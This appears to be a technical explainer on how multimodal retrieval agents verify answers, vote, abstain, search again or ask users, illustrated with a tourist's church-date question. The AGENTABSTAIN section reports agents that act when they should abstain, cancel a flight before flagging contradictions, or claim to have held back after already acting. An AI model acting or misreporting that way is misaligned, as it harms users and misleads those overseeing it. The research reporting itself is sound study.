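The 1720 article is clear, consistent and answers the question, so a model that has accepted it has little basis for rejecting it. A designer might therefore have another agent check the answer before the tourist sees it. This can be a different model, or the same model called again with different instructions. Such checks stop many unsupported answers when the evidence is visibly damaged or missing, but they probably help less when every agent relies on the same misleading article.

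### Four ways to arrange the agents

Most systems use one of four arrangements or combine several. For the tourist's question, they would work like this:

- With a reasoner and a verifier, the reasoner reads the article and proposes "1720" with its reasons. The verifier gets the same question, photograph and article, and either approves the answer or replaces it with "I don't know".
- With repeated revision, the verifier can also send the answer back with comments. The system declines if the two still disagree after a fixed number of rounds.
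- With independent answers, several agents reply without seeing what the others wrote, and a program compares the replies or counts them as votes.
- With separate evidence paths, the agents work from different material. One might answer from the retrieved article and another from parametric knowledge, and the system releases an answer only if the two match.

Comparing the conclusions of several agents or evidence paths before releasing an answer is known as cross-verification.

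Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *InEx*, argue that people make reliable decisions by first thinking a question through to reduce their own uncertainty and then asking others who see it differently. Their system follows the same two steps. A decision agent estimates its uncertainty and uses the estimate to guide its reasoning. An editing agent and several self-reflection agents then check the response against text and images and refine it over repeated rounds. The researchers report gains of 4% to 27% on general and hallucination benchmarks, without any training. These gains could come from more correct answers as well as from fewer unsupported ones, so they don't show whether the agents decline when they should.

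### Two answers and a chain of checks

*Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG* argues that a system should accept fewer answers in return for fewer errors. Its system came third in the first task of the KDD Cup 2025, a contest that used the CRAG-MM benchmark and punished wrong answers. It works in five steps:

1. A small model decides whether the question needs outside information. If it does, the system searches and keeps up to three relevant paragraphs.
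2. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answers the question twice, once with the paragraphs and once without.
3. The same model judges whether the two answers agree with each other and fit the paragraphs and the photograph.
4. In a chain of verification, the model checks the answer it gave with the paragraphs, first as a whole and then by splitting the question into parts. It gives a confidence between 0 and 1.
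5. The system releases that answer if the two versions agree and the confidence is at least 0.9, or 1.0 if the search found nothing useful. Otherwise it says "I don't know".

| System | Right (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25.0 | 15.4 | 59.6 | −0.346 |
| Model with retrieval | 27.9 | 9.6 | 62.5 | −0.346 |
| Without steps 3 and 4 | 3.8 | 95.2 | 1.0 | 0.029 |
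| Without step 4 | 4.8 | 95.2 | 0.0 | 0.048 |
| Full system | 14.4 | 82.7 | 2.9 | 0.115 |

Compared with plain retrieval, the full system avoided about 4.4 wrong answers for each right one it lost. But the sample is small: the percentages are consistent with a test of 104 questions, of which the system answered 18 and got three wrong. Its selective error, the share of its answers that were wrong, is therefore 17%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 41%.

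The two rows with missing steps don't fit the rule in step 5, which requires an answer to pass both the agreement check and the confidence check. Removing one check should release more answers, but the system declined 95% of questions without the chain of verification and 83% with it. The reduced versions must have used a different rule for releasing answers, so the table can't show how much each check contributes.

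The comparison with parametric knowledge has the same weakness as Setiawan's conflict check, because the model usually has no date for a village church. The system would rightly decline to give 1720, but it would usually also decline to give 1764 after reading it in the right article.

### What a verifier gains and loses

The most detailed test of verifiers is MM-AQA, the benchmark that Madhusudhan and colleagues published in April 2026. They started with answerable questions from two existing test sets and made about half of them unanswerable:

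- The picture part has 553 college-level science, engineering and medical questions from MMMU. The researchers masked, cropped, blurred or darkened the image, or rewrote the question so that the image couldn't answer it or several answers were defensible.
- The document part has 1,526 questions about long documents from MMLongBench-Doc. The researchers hid or blurred the pages with the evidence, corrupted numbers and tables, added a contradictory note, or asked about a period the document didn't cover.

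A program chose the damage to suit each question. For instance, it didn't mask an image if the question was answerable from its text alone. Two vision-language models then checked the results, and the researchers discarded about 15% of the items. Human annotators confirmed 98% of the unanswerable items in a sample. The final set has 2,079 items, including 942 unanswerable ones.

The researchers tested three models, all since superseded, in three setups: alone, with a verifier that had a single pass, and with a verifier that could ask for revisions over up to three rounds. They told the verifier to look for flaws and to treat approving a wrong answer as worse than abstaining. It could not substitute its own answer. The table shows results with the standard prompt, which doesn't mention abstention to the reasoner.

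| Model and design | Pictures: right on answerable (%) | Pictures: abstained on unanswerable (%) | Documents: right on answerable (%) | Documents: abstained on unanswerable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 60.7 | 1.2 | 67.3 | 17.0 |
| with verifier | 38.2 | 82.9 | 46.2 | 85.2 |
| with revision | 39.3 | 77.8 | 46.1 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5 alone | 68.3 | 4.9 | 62.9 | 2.0 |
| with verifier | 53.6 | 61.7 | 55.8 | 69.4 |
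| with revision | 59.1 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B alone | 50.0 | 4.0 | 58.2 | 3.6 |
| with verifier | 36.0 | 56.2 | 45.0 | 64.4 |
| with revision | 33.7 | 70.0 | 50.1 | 58.6 |

The verifier made every model abstain far more often on unanswerable questions, but it also made every model lose right answers. On the picture part, it removed about 67 of Claude's 182 right answers, along with about 83 wrong answers to answerable questions and 207 answers to unanswerable ones. If any answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong, selective error (the share of given answers that are wrong) fell from about 67% to 40%.

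Whether the verifier helps depends on how often the evidence is bad. With GPT-5, it removed about 44 right answers and 18 wrong ones from the answerable picture questions, which lowered the truthfulness score there. It made up for this on the unanswerable questions, where it stopped 57% of answers. By these figures, the verifier raises the overall score only if more than about 13% of questions are unanswerable. In MM-AQA the share is 45%, which is probably higher than in most real use.

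A strict prompt achieved part of the same effect without other agents. It included a warning that the model's mistakes would get the designer fined and imprisoned, and an instruction to answer only if very confident. With this prompt, Claude abstained on 41.7% of the unanswerable picture questions and 71.2% of the unanswerable document questions, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell by only 1.0 and 2.7 points, respectively. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models can detect some of their uncertainty but suppress it under ordinary prompts.

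The researchers compared designs on both tasks at once using a correlation measure that is 1 for a perfect system and 0 for one that decides at random. On the picture part, Claude alone scored 0.334 when prompted to work out what evidence was present and what was missing before answering, while the best score with a verifier was 0.287. On the document part, the same prompt scored 0.284, against 0.383 with a verifier, and the researchers say that extra agents are most justified there. But Claude alone reached 0.430 on documents with the best of the other prompts they tried, so a single model had the highest score on both parts. The researchers picked the best prompt for each system using the test questions themselves, which inflates all of these scores somewhat.

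Further rounds didn't help Claude or GPT-5. Claude's best score on the picture part was 0.287 with a single pass and 0.224 with revision. With GPT-5, revision recovered some right answers, but the system abstained much less often on unanswerable questions. No new evidence arrives between rounds, so a reasoner told what is missing may write a more convincing answer without having better support for it. On both parts, Qwen scored lower with either kind of verifier than it did alone. The researchers suggest that more rounds amplify the errors of a model that judges its own uncertainty badly.

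### Which kinds of damage the model notices

Madhusudhan and colleagues also broke the results down by type of damage, but only for Claude working alone with the strict prompt and step-by-step reasoning, so the percentages don't measure what a verifier catches.

| Damage | Items | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures: image masked or cropped | 80 | 26.2 |
| Pictures: image blurred, darkened or covered by bars | 60 | 43.3 |
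| Pictures: several answers defensible | 48 | 45.8 |
| Pictures: question asks for something the image can't show | 65 | 78.5 |
| Documents: contradictory note added | 85 | 37.6 |
| Documents: question outside the document's coverage | 54 | 64.8 |
| Documents: numbers or tables corrupted | 196 | 71.4 |
| Documents: evidence removed | 354 | 86.4 |

The researchers think a model abstains when the structure of the input makes the problem obvious, as with a hidden page. The masked images don't fit this explanation well. Some had black rectangles over at least 70% of their area, yet the model still usually answered. The researchers suggest that the intact question led it to guess from the visible fragments.

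The result for contradictions can also be read more favorably, because the researchers added the false note to a document that still contained the correct evidence. A careful reader might reasonably trust a full report over a stray note at the end, but the benchmark counts only abstention as correct.

MM-AQA doesn't test the tourist's problem. The researchers supplied the evidence and then damaged it, so no system had to search, and no item paired a photograph with an intact article about a look-alike. The closest items are questions that mention something absent from the image, but the mismatch is visible in the question. The verifier also sees the same evidence as the reasoner, so if it checks whether the article supports "1720", it will find that the article does.

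### Why agents make the same mistake

Two agents are a better safeguard than one only to the extent that they fail on different questions. Suppose that each agent misses an unsupported answer with probability e, and that their misses correlate at r. Both then miss it with probability

e² + r·e(1 − e)

The e² term is the value for independent agents. The other term is the covariance, which is r times e(1 − e), the variance of one agent's misses. The results for e = 0.3 are below.

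| Correlation of misses | Both agents miss | Share of one agent's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 15.3% | 49% |
| 0.6 | 21.6% | 28% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 0% |

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, measured how strongly errors correlated between GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, three models from different developers. In a text-only task, the models used the same retrieved web pages to decide whether 1,189 events had happened. Their errors correlated at between 0.529 and 0.689. A vote weighted by confidence was right 83.43% of the time, only one percentage point more than the best single model. If the errors had been independent, even a simple majority vote would have been right about 88% of the time or more.

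These were yes-or-no questions, so any two models that were both wrong gave the same answer. If two agents guess the date of a church, they will probably guess different years, and comparing their answers will show that at least one is wrong. But if both copy 1720 from the same article, they will agree even if that date is wrong.

Shared evidence alone can produce correlations of this size. Suppose a quarter of the unsupported answers come from articles about look-alikes, and each agent misses 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Suppose also that the agents have nothing in common except the article they read. Each agent then misses 30% of unsupported answers overall, and both miss 21%, which gives a correlation of 0.57. About 96% of the answers that get past both agents come from look-alikes. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that giving the verifier different evidence would help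 more than using a different model for it.

Letting the agents talk to each other can make their answers less accurate. When Kota had the three models read each other's reasoning and revise their answers, accuracy fell to about 76%, below that of every model on its own. Kota attributes this to confident but wrong models persuading the ones that had been right.

An error can also grow as agents pass their work on. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Multi-Agent System*, describe how one agent misreads an image and writes down the mistake, which later agents then treat as fact. They measured attention in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an older open model, as it answered questions about which objects an image contained. Average attention to the image fell from 0.165 at the first agent's turn to 0.099 at the tenth and 0.063 at the twentieth, while attention to the instructions, which include what earlier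 agents wrote, rose. Few systems chain twenty agents, so the drop in a typical one would be smaller.

To fix this, the researchers pass a small selection of the encoded image along with the text. For two similar models working in a simple chain, this raised the average score over eight benchmarks by 3.1% and 3.5%. A simpler precaution for the tourist's agents is to give each one the original photograph, because a verifier that receives only the description "a white baroque church, probably Saint Anne's" cannot tell that the name is wrong.

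### Giving the agents a second view

One way to reduce shared error is to have the model look again at a different part of the image. Raiaan and Fahad (2026), in *EVADE*, do this for medical images with a single model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They argue that a model checking its own text tends to agree with itself without really consulting the image. In their system, the model first answers from the whole image, and that answer is released if confidence is high. Otherwise, the model picks the most relevant region and answers again from an enlarged view of it. If the two answers agree and confidence is high enough, the system releases the new one. If the answers differ, the model looks at both views together and either answers or abstains.

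| Dataset | Accuracy when answering everything (%) | Coverage with EVADE (%) | Accuracy on answered questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 74.1 | 96.8 | 72.0 |
| SLAKE | 70.7 | 84.9 | 66.9 |
| PathVQA | 63.9 | 70.5 | 68.9 |

On two of the three datasets, the answers that EVADE released were less accurate than the model's answers to all the questions. Per hundred SLAKE questions, the system gave about 14 fewer right answers and only one fewer wrong one. The truthfulness score works out lower with EVADE than without it on all three datasets. Raiaan and Fahad report an improvement because they judge the system mainly by how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy and how well it ranks answers from safe to risky. Both measures improved on every dataset. A better ranking helps the tourist only if the designer also sets a good threshold.

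The experiment also tested whether the second view itself helped. Reading the whole image again worked almost as well as enlarging a region, and enlarging a random region worked about as well as enlarging the one the model chose. Removing the agreement rule did more harm on two of the datasets. The model was fairly good at finding the relevant region but rarely used it to correct its answer. Apparently, one small model still makes much the same mistakes when it reads two views of the same photograph.

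### Comparing what the agents looked at

Agents can also agree on an answer for different reasons. *Seeing Before Agreeing* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) has three different vision-language models draw boxes around the parts of the image that support their answers and describe what those parts show. If all the answers, boxes and descriptions match, the system releases the answer. If they don't, each model receives the others' answers and boxes and tries once more. The system then prefers the answer with the most votes among those whose supporting models relied on the same part of the image.

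In a pilot study of 300 questions, the researchers compared accuracy with and without matching boxes.

| Answers | Boxes | Questions | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | Match | 107 | 86.0% |
| All agree | Don't match | 85 | 77.6% |
| Disagree | Don't match | 108 | 52.8% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that agreement on the answer isn't enough. But the gap between 86.0% and 77.6% could be due to chance in groups this small, whereas the gap between agreement and disagreement is too large to be chance. Requiring matching boxes would also make a system that already answered only when all three models agreed on the answer lose 66 right answers while avoiding 19 wrong ones.

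The full system averaged 72.7% accuracy over six benchmarks, compared with 69.6% for a debate that ended in a vote and 66.4% for the best single model. It needed about four model calls per question, and more than one round of revision lowered its accuracy. The system has no option to decline, so when no group of agents has matching evidence, it returns the answer with the most votes.

In the tourist's case, the boxes would show only that the agents had looked at the same tower. To catch the look-alike, the agents would have to draw boxes on both the tourist's photograph and the article's picture, and say which details match. The researchers didn't test that, but it would let a verifier see how the agents compared the churches.

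### Separating hesitation from conflict

A program can also measure how far the agents disagree. Yu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *CUSP*, sample ten answers from each model, group the ones that mean the same thing, and work out how often each model gives each answer. They then average these frequencies over the models. The entropy of the average, a measure of how widely it is spread over different answers, splits exactly into two parts:

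pooled uncertainty = average uncertainty of the models + conflict between them

Two agents that know of the dates 1720 and 1764 show the difference, with uncertainty in bits.

| What the agents answer | Pooled uncertainty | Average uncertainty | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gives 1720 half the time and 1764 half the time | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One always gives 1720, the other always 1764 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
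| Both always give 1720 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer could respond differently to the top two rows. Hesitant agents probably need better evidence, while confident agents that disagree may have read about different churches. The bottom row is the tourist's problem, where the method reports no uncertainty. The researchers acknowledge that low conflict doesn't mean the answer is correct, because the models may share an error.

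Teams of three models answered 600 science and expert-level questions without retrieval. Each measure was scored on how well it ranked wrong answers above right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pooled uncertainty scored 0.764 for small open models and 0.906 for larger ones. For commercial models, conflict was the better signal, at 0.819. The pooled answers were 5.6 to 13.0 percentage points more accurate than those of the average single model.

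The results were much weaker in a system that resembled an agent. A coordinator that couldn't see the image sent three rounds of questions to three small vision-language models and answered from their replies. It got 37 of 100 questions wrong, and pooled uncertainty scored 0.619 at best in ranking those errors. Some errors arose when the coordinator drew the wrong conclusion from consistent replies, which a measure of disagreement between the three models can't detect.

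None of these remedies gives the agents evidence from outside the photograph and the first search. For the church, a designer could provide such evidence by changing the verifier's task. The verifier would receive the tourist's photograph and the article's picture, without the name or date, and decide only whether they show the same building. It would then have no plausible date to approve, though it might still mistake one church for the other if they look enough alike. A separate search, using the tourist's location or a crop of the tower, would add evidence that the reasoner didn't have.

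### Counting abstentions as votes

When several agents vote, some may decline, and the designer has to decide how to count those abstentions. If one agent answers "1720" and two say "I don't know", a program that ignores abstentions gives the tourist 1720 based on a single vote, while one that requires a majority of all the agents declines to answer.

We can calculate the effect for three independent agents if each answers correctly 50% of the time, answers incorrectly 20% and declines 30%, and all wrong agents give the same answer.

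| Rule | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Selective error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 50.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 29 |
| Most votes, ignoring abstentions | 63.5 | 15.8 | 20.7 | 20 |
| At least two of the three agree | 50.0 | 10.4 | 39.6 | 17 |
| Majority, but any abstention blocks | 27.5 | 6.8 | 65.7 | 20 |
| All three agree | 12.5 | 0.8 | 86.7 | 6 |

Requiring two matching answers gives as many right answers as one agent and about half as many wrong ones. If any abstention blocks the answer, the system declines two-thirds of questions, but its answers are no more reliable than when it ignores abstentions. This is because, in this example, whether one agent abstains is unrelated to whether the others are right. If the agents were perfectly correlated, every rule would give the same result as one agent alone.

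Real agents fall somewhere in between. Kota found that when the three models were unanimous and highly confident, they were right 97.87% of the time, on 47% of the questions. That is a good result for a simple rule, although the models shared their evidence. Repeated votes from a single model did much worse in MM-AQA, where Madhusudhan and colleagues sampled ten answers from Claude and abstained unless at least six agreed. On the picture part, the correlation measure was −0.109, slightly worse than deciding at random. The researchers suggest that the samples differed because the model read the images inconsistently, not because it detected missing evidence.

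An abstention can be more informative if the agent has to give a reason. Suppose one agent reads a church's date in an article. A second agent's failure to remember the church is no reason to doubt that date, but if it notices that the tower in the article has a different roof from the one in the photo, that should block the answer even if every other agent votes for it. The designer could therefore let agents reply with an answer, "no evidence" or "evidence about the wrong entity", and treat only the last as a veto. Since one mistaken agent could then block a right answer, the designer should also count how often agents use the veto when the article is about the right entity.

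None of the tests described here has separate results for missing evidence and for evidence about the wrong entity. The KDD Cup system comes closest, because the contest's search tools returned misleading material by design, but its results combine all the questions. A designer can test the two cases separately by giving the agents each photograph three times, once with the right article, once with the same article minus the date, and once with the look-alike's article. If a verifier stops most answers in the second case but few in the third, it is checking whether the article contains a date, not whether it describes the right church.

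## What to do when the evidence fails: search again, ask, answer in part or stop

After a check rejects the 1720 article, the agent still owes the tourist a reply. It can decline at once, but something more useful is often available:

- A new image search makes sense if the agent has the wrong church or no church at all.
- A new text search makes sense if the agent has confirmed the church but not found the date.
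- A question to the tourist helps if the tourist probably knows something the agent can't look up, such as the name of the village.
- A partial answer lets the tourist use whatever the agent has established.
- Stopping is right when more searching is unlikely to help and the tourist can't help either.

Whether the agent should search again, ask, answer in part or stop depends on what went wrong, and a low confidence score doesn't show that. The agent should therefore record what is missing. When asked for the date of a church, for example, it should record whether it failed to identify the church or only failed to find the date.

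### Choosing the next search

Chen and colleagues had the right answers, so they could sort failed attempts by cause to train their agent. In use, the agent doesn't have those answers and has to work out for itself whether it has the right church, when it may already have misidentified it.

Without this training, search tools barely improved the model's accuracy. The untrained model answered 64.8% of questions without searching and got 24.4% right on InfoSeek, compared with 23.7% when it had no tools. After training, it answered only 5.4% without searching and got 48.7% right. Always starting with an image search gave 27.7% accuracy, and always searching with a caption gave 30.5%. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the agent's choice of searches, but training also improved its reading. When they supplied the right article, the trained agent answered 62.1% of questions correctly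 and the untrained model 41.4%.

The table shows the agent's results for each route to an answer. Because the agent never declined, its truthfulness score depends only on its accuracy.

| Route | Share of questions (%) | Right article found (%) | Right answers (%) | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.4 | – | 69.7 | 0.39 |
| Image search | 25.7 | 65.9 | 56.0 | 0.12 |
| Text search | 36.1 | 81.6 | 49.5 | −0.01 |
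| Image search, then text search | 15.7 | 55.2 | 43.5 | −0.13 |
| Two text searches | 17.1 | 70.3 | 41.1 | −0.18 |

Needing a second search is a warning sign, though the search itself may do no harm, since questions that need two searches are probably harder. If the agent had declined after every second search, it would have lost about 14 right answers and avoided 19 wrong ones per hundred questions.

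None of these routes contains two image searches. The agent always searches with the whole photograph and gets only the closest match, so a second search would return the same article. To get a different result for the tourist, the agent could crop the photograph to the tower, restrict the search to nearby churches, or ask for the next batch of candidates, as MMAgent-R2 does. A new text search also has to differ from the last one, and Chen and colleagues required each rewritten query in their training examples to differ meaningfully from the one before.

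### When more searching stops paying

Searching also takes time. The trained agent took 2.1 times as long as the same model answering directly. *Adaptive Termination in Agentic Multimodal RAG via Cross Modal Evidence Grounding* (2026) proposes a rule for when to stop. After each round, the system scores how well text, images and structured data support the claims in its answer, and how well the three agree. It stops when the relative improvement over the previous score is too small.

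A simple version of such a ratio would be

r = (new score − old score) / old score

with a rule to stop when r is below 0.05. If the score rises from 0.40 to 0.60, r is 0.5 and the agent searches again. If it then rises to 0.62, r is 0.03 and the agent stops.

On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, the system reached 90.0% faithfulness and reduced hallucination by 80% compared with ordinary RAG. It used only 1.1 rounds on average, so it rarely had to decide whether to run a third, and the result is only weak evidence of how well the rule handles long searches. ScienceQA is a better test, and there the system matched the best iterative system on how well evidence supported its claims while using 2.3 times fewer rounds.

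A small ratio means only that searching has stopped helping. The agent can answer if the score has levelled off at 0.9, but should ask or decline if it has levelled off at 0.2. Like the sufficiency check, this rule should come after the identity check, because the 1720 article would probably score high in the first round and end the search.

### Whether a search corrects an earlier mistake

Suppose the agent has already told the tourist 1720, and the tourist asks it to check. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) studied this situation in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, using text-only questions that need several documents. They took a wrong answer that each model had given without evidence, inserted it into the conversation as an earlier answer, and supplied different kinds of passages. Neutral passages were on topic but contained neither the right answer nor the wrong one. Partial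 passages came from relevant documents but lacked the right answer.

The four open models differed greatly in how often they abstained. These rates combine runs with and without an earlier answer.

| Model | Abstained, neutral passages (%) | Abstained, partial passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.8 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 41.8 | 27.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.9 | 21.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 0.6 | 0.2 |

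When the models did answer, they often repeated the earlier mistake. With neutral passages, they repeated it in 58.6% of their answers if it had been presented as a best guess, and in 81.8% if it had been presented as fact. With partial passages, the shares were 29.5% and 53.2%. An earlier answer can also turn an abstention into an error. Gemma declined 383 questions when it had neutral passages and no earlier answer. Once the conversation contained a confident wrong answer, it repeated that answer on 160 of them. An agent that has only guessed at a church should therefore say so the first time, both to inform the tourist and to make itself less likely to repeat a wrong guess later.

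When the passages contained the right answer, three of the models repeated a confident mistake in at most 3% of responses. Nemotron did so in 27.5%, and its accuracy fell from 73.2% to 57.2%. When the user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, gpt-oss, by contrast, declined more often than it agreed, and its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 82.4%.

When Qwen3.5 and Nemotron could search for themselves, a wrong earlier answer raised the share of responses that named it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. The difference between these rates and the much worse ones above doesn't measure the benefit of searching, because the wording, questions and scoring also differed.

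Models also failed in new ways when they could search. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of correct documents found by 8.6 percentage points, but raised accuracy by only 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −5 to 6. In a smaller test of about 25 questions per model, the researchers put the correct page at the top of the first results, but the models opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of runs. Placing the decisive passage in the model's input raised accuracy over unaided search by 57.1 points for Qwen3.5 and 26.0 points for Nemotron.

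Even then, in 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer. A designer who adds a search budget should also make sure the agent ends with an answer or an explicit abstention.

### Asking the tourist or looking again

Some gaps are in the question, and no search can fill them. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, asked 50 people to write questions for a robot that had seen the inside of a home. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% lacked information that the robot would need. The researchers then built a benchmark, AbstainEQA, from 1,636 answerable questions and 1,636 that call for abstention. The latter are of five types:

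- The answer requires a physical action, such as opening a box.
- The question could refer to several things, such as "the white cabinet" in a room with two.
- The robot's observations don't contain the information, such as who put a vase on a table.
- The question assumes something false, such as a teddy bear that isn't there.
- The answer is a matter of taste.

Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best of the models tested, abstained on 42.8% of these questions, GPT-5 on 22.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on only 1.0%. People abstained on 91.2%. All three models have newer successors. Gemini recognised 86.3% of the cases in which information was unavailable but only 4.4% of those in which the question could refer to several things, while people recognised 88.6% of these ambiguous cases. Gemini's weakness here is serious because ambiguous references are the cases that a short question to the user would most easily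 resolve.

An agent that can move might look around instead. In a test of 184 questions, making the questions unclear lowered the share of runs in which a robot reached its target from 77.2% to 61.4% and raised the average number of frames it processed from 35.9 to 51.4. More views of a house don't reveal which pillow the user meant. A second photograph may help the tourist's agent if the first hides the doorway, but if the first shows two churches, the agent has to ask which one the tourist means.

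Wu and colleagues regard abstention as the step before a clarifying question, since an agent has to notice that it can't answer before it can ask for help. Telling the model when to abstain doesn't teach it to notice this reliably. One such prompt raised the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised from 28.6% to 75.9%, but only 56.8% of its abstentions were justified. Half the questions were unanswerable, so abstaining at random would have reached 50%. An agent that abstained this way would often ask the tourist needless questions.

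Training scored higher, with 83.3% recognised, but the result was the same when the researchers replaced the images with random ones. The model had learned which wordings usually call for abstention. That doesn't help with the tourist's question, which is worded the same whether or not the photograph is clear.

A rough calculation shows when a question is worth the interruption. Let p be the probability that the agent's best candidate is the right church, and a the probability that the tourist's reply settles the matter. Let k be the cost of asking, in points of the truthfulness score. Suppose the agent has a correct date for each candidate. If p is at least one half, asking beats answering immediately when

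k < 2a(1 − p)

With a = 0.8, the agent should accept a penalty k for asking of up to 0.64 when p is 0.6, but only up to 0.08 when p is 0.95. If p is below one half, the agent would otherwise decline, so it should ask when k is less than a.

The question should also be one the tourist can answer without help. "Which village were you in?" is better than "Is this Saint Anne's?", because a tourist who doesn't know may say yes to the second.

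### Answering in part

The agent can give a partial answer before it has settled on one church. If the remaining candidates date from 1720 and 1764, it can say that the church is probably from the eighteenth century, because that is true of both. In general, it can give the most specific statement that holds for every candidate it hasn't ruled out. It should mention that its answer depends on the list of candidates, which may not include the right church.

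Even in a partial answer, the agent should give the church's name only after the identity check has confirmed it. If it replies "This is Saint Martin's, but I couldn't find the date" and the name is wrong, the tourist will look up the date of another church. The truthfulness score gives no special credit for a correct name without a date, so a designer who wants such replies has to score them separately.

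### When the agent can act as well as answer

A mistake can do more harm if the tourist's agent can also book a tour. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents with tools recognise when they shouldn't act. The benchmark has 263 pairs of text-based tasks in simulated software environments. In one version of each task the agent should go ahead, and in the other a single change makes that wrong. An agent earns credit for a pair only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

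The table lists eight scenario types and the percentage of pairs that three leading models got right. The tour examples are invented. An agent can notice the problems in the top five rows before it uses any tool, but those in the bottom three only while it works.

| Scenario | Example | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | No date for the tour | 69.4 | 55.3 | 60.5 |
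| Ambiguous action | "Sort out my tour" | 33.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Conflicting constraints | A morning tour that starts after 3 pm | 63.5 | 68.6 | 40.6 |
| High stakes | A large donation to the church | 53.3 | 48.1 | 43.3 |
| Insufficient tools | No tool for booking | 96.7 | 80.0 | 75.4 |
| Tool failure | The booking tool returns an error | 49.2 | 66.3 | 76.1 |
| Conflicting evidence | Photograph and booking page show different churches | 36.7 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
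| Emergent risk | A page warns that the tower is unsafe | 74.2 | 66.7 | 60.7 |
| Average | | 59.5 | 59.4 | 52.5 |

GPT-4o came last of the 17 models, with 33.0%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks on which they should act and 59.1% of those on which they should abstain. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at abstaining than at acting. Conflicting evidence, the scenario closest to the look-alike, was the hardest, with an average of 28%.

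Liu and colleagues count only an explicit refusal or a request for clarification as abstaining. An agent fails if it stops silently, or if it expresses doubts but acts anyway. Of the runs in which the agent should have abstained, 59.9% passed. In 17.8% the agent did nothing harmful but never said that it had declined, and in 19.7% it went ahead. In the other 2.6% it claimed to have held back when it had already acted or answered.

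When the problem appeared during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned the warning sign. On one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The tourist's agent should finish identifying the church before it pays for a tour, because correcting the mistake later won't recover the money.

### When a wrong identity enters memory

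An agent that keeps notes between conversations can turn one misidentification into lasting evidence:

1. The agent mistakes the church for Saint Anne's and saves the note "The user visited Saint Anne's, built in 1720."
2. A week later, the tourist asks which church on the trip was the oldest. The agent finds the note, which contains neither the photograph nor any sign that the name was a guess.
3. The agent uses 1720 in its answer and saves that answer too. It now has two notes that agree, and both rest on the same mistake.

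Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MMA*, try to limit such damage by giving every retrieved note a score between 0 and 1:

score = w₁ × source + w₂ × recency + w₃ × agreement

The weights add up to 1. The source value is a fixed rating of how trustworthy the note's origin is. The recency value halves at a regular interval, so if that interval is 30 days, a 60-day-old note gets 0.25. The agreement value is the average of related notes' scores, each multiplied by how similar that note's content is. The agent favours notes with high scores and can abstain when none scores high enough.

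Lu and colleagues extended the memory system MIRIX, but their gains over it on two existing text benchmarks were small. Accuracy on FEVER, which tests fact checking, rose from 59.87% to 59.93%. On LoCoMo, which uses long conversations, a version without the agreement term reduced the number of wrong answers from 317 to 298.

The differences are larger on their own benchmark, MMA-Bench. Each case is a series of conversations in which a usually reliable speaker and an unreliable one disagree, and a picture may settle the disagreement. The table shows results when the agents saw the actual pictures.

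| Case | Measure | MIRIX | MMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture supports the reliable speaker | Accuracy | 0% | 50.0% |
| Picture supports the unreliable speaker | Accuracy | 0% | 41.2% |
| Picture is too vague | Accuracy | 96.7% | 40.0% |
| No valid evidence | Score, at most 1 | 1.00 | −0.38 |
| All cases | Accuracy | 46.7% | 42.2% |

MIRIX replied "Unknown" almost every time, usually because it had failed to retrieve the relevant notes. That was correct only in the cases without an answer. MMA resolved some real conflicts but answered in many cases where it should have abstained, and its overall accuracy was lower. The 41.2% could also come from just seven cases out of 17. With captions in place of pictures, MMA scored 0.69 in the cases without valid evidence, so the pictures seem to have made it too confident.

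The tourist's bad note would probably still score well, because it is recent, its date comes from an encyclopedia, and a second note matches it. Even a correct note saying that the church dates from 1764 might count as support for the bad one, because the wording is almost the same. Recency is also a poor guide to whether a construction date is right, since the date doesn't change over time.

A designer could store the photograph with each note, mark the name as confirmed or guessed, and record which identification the note depends on. The agent could then count notes that share an identification as one source and withdraw them all if that identification turns out to be wrong.

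### Replies to the church question

In the replies below, Saint Martin's is the church in the photograph and Saint Anne's is the look-alike. The reply about the look-alike leaves out the date, 1720, because the tourist might remember it and forget the warning. A correction has to repeat the date so that the tourist knows what to discard.

| What failed | Reply |
|---|---|
| The search found only the look-alike | "I couldn't identify this church. The closest match has a different spire, so I haven't used its date. Which village were you in?" |
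| The article on the right church has no date | "This is Saint Martin's. The coat of arms above the door matches. I searched twice but found no construction date." |
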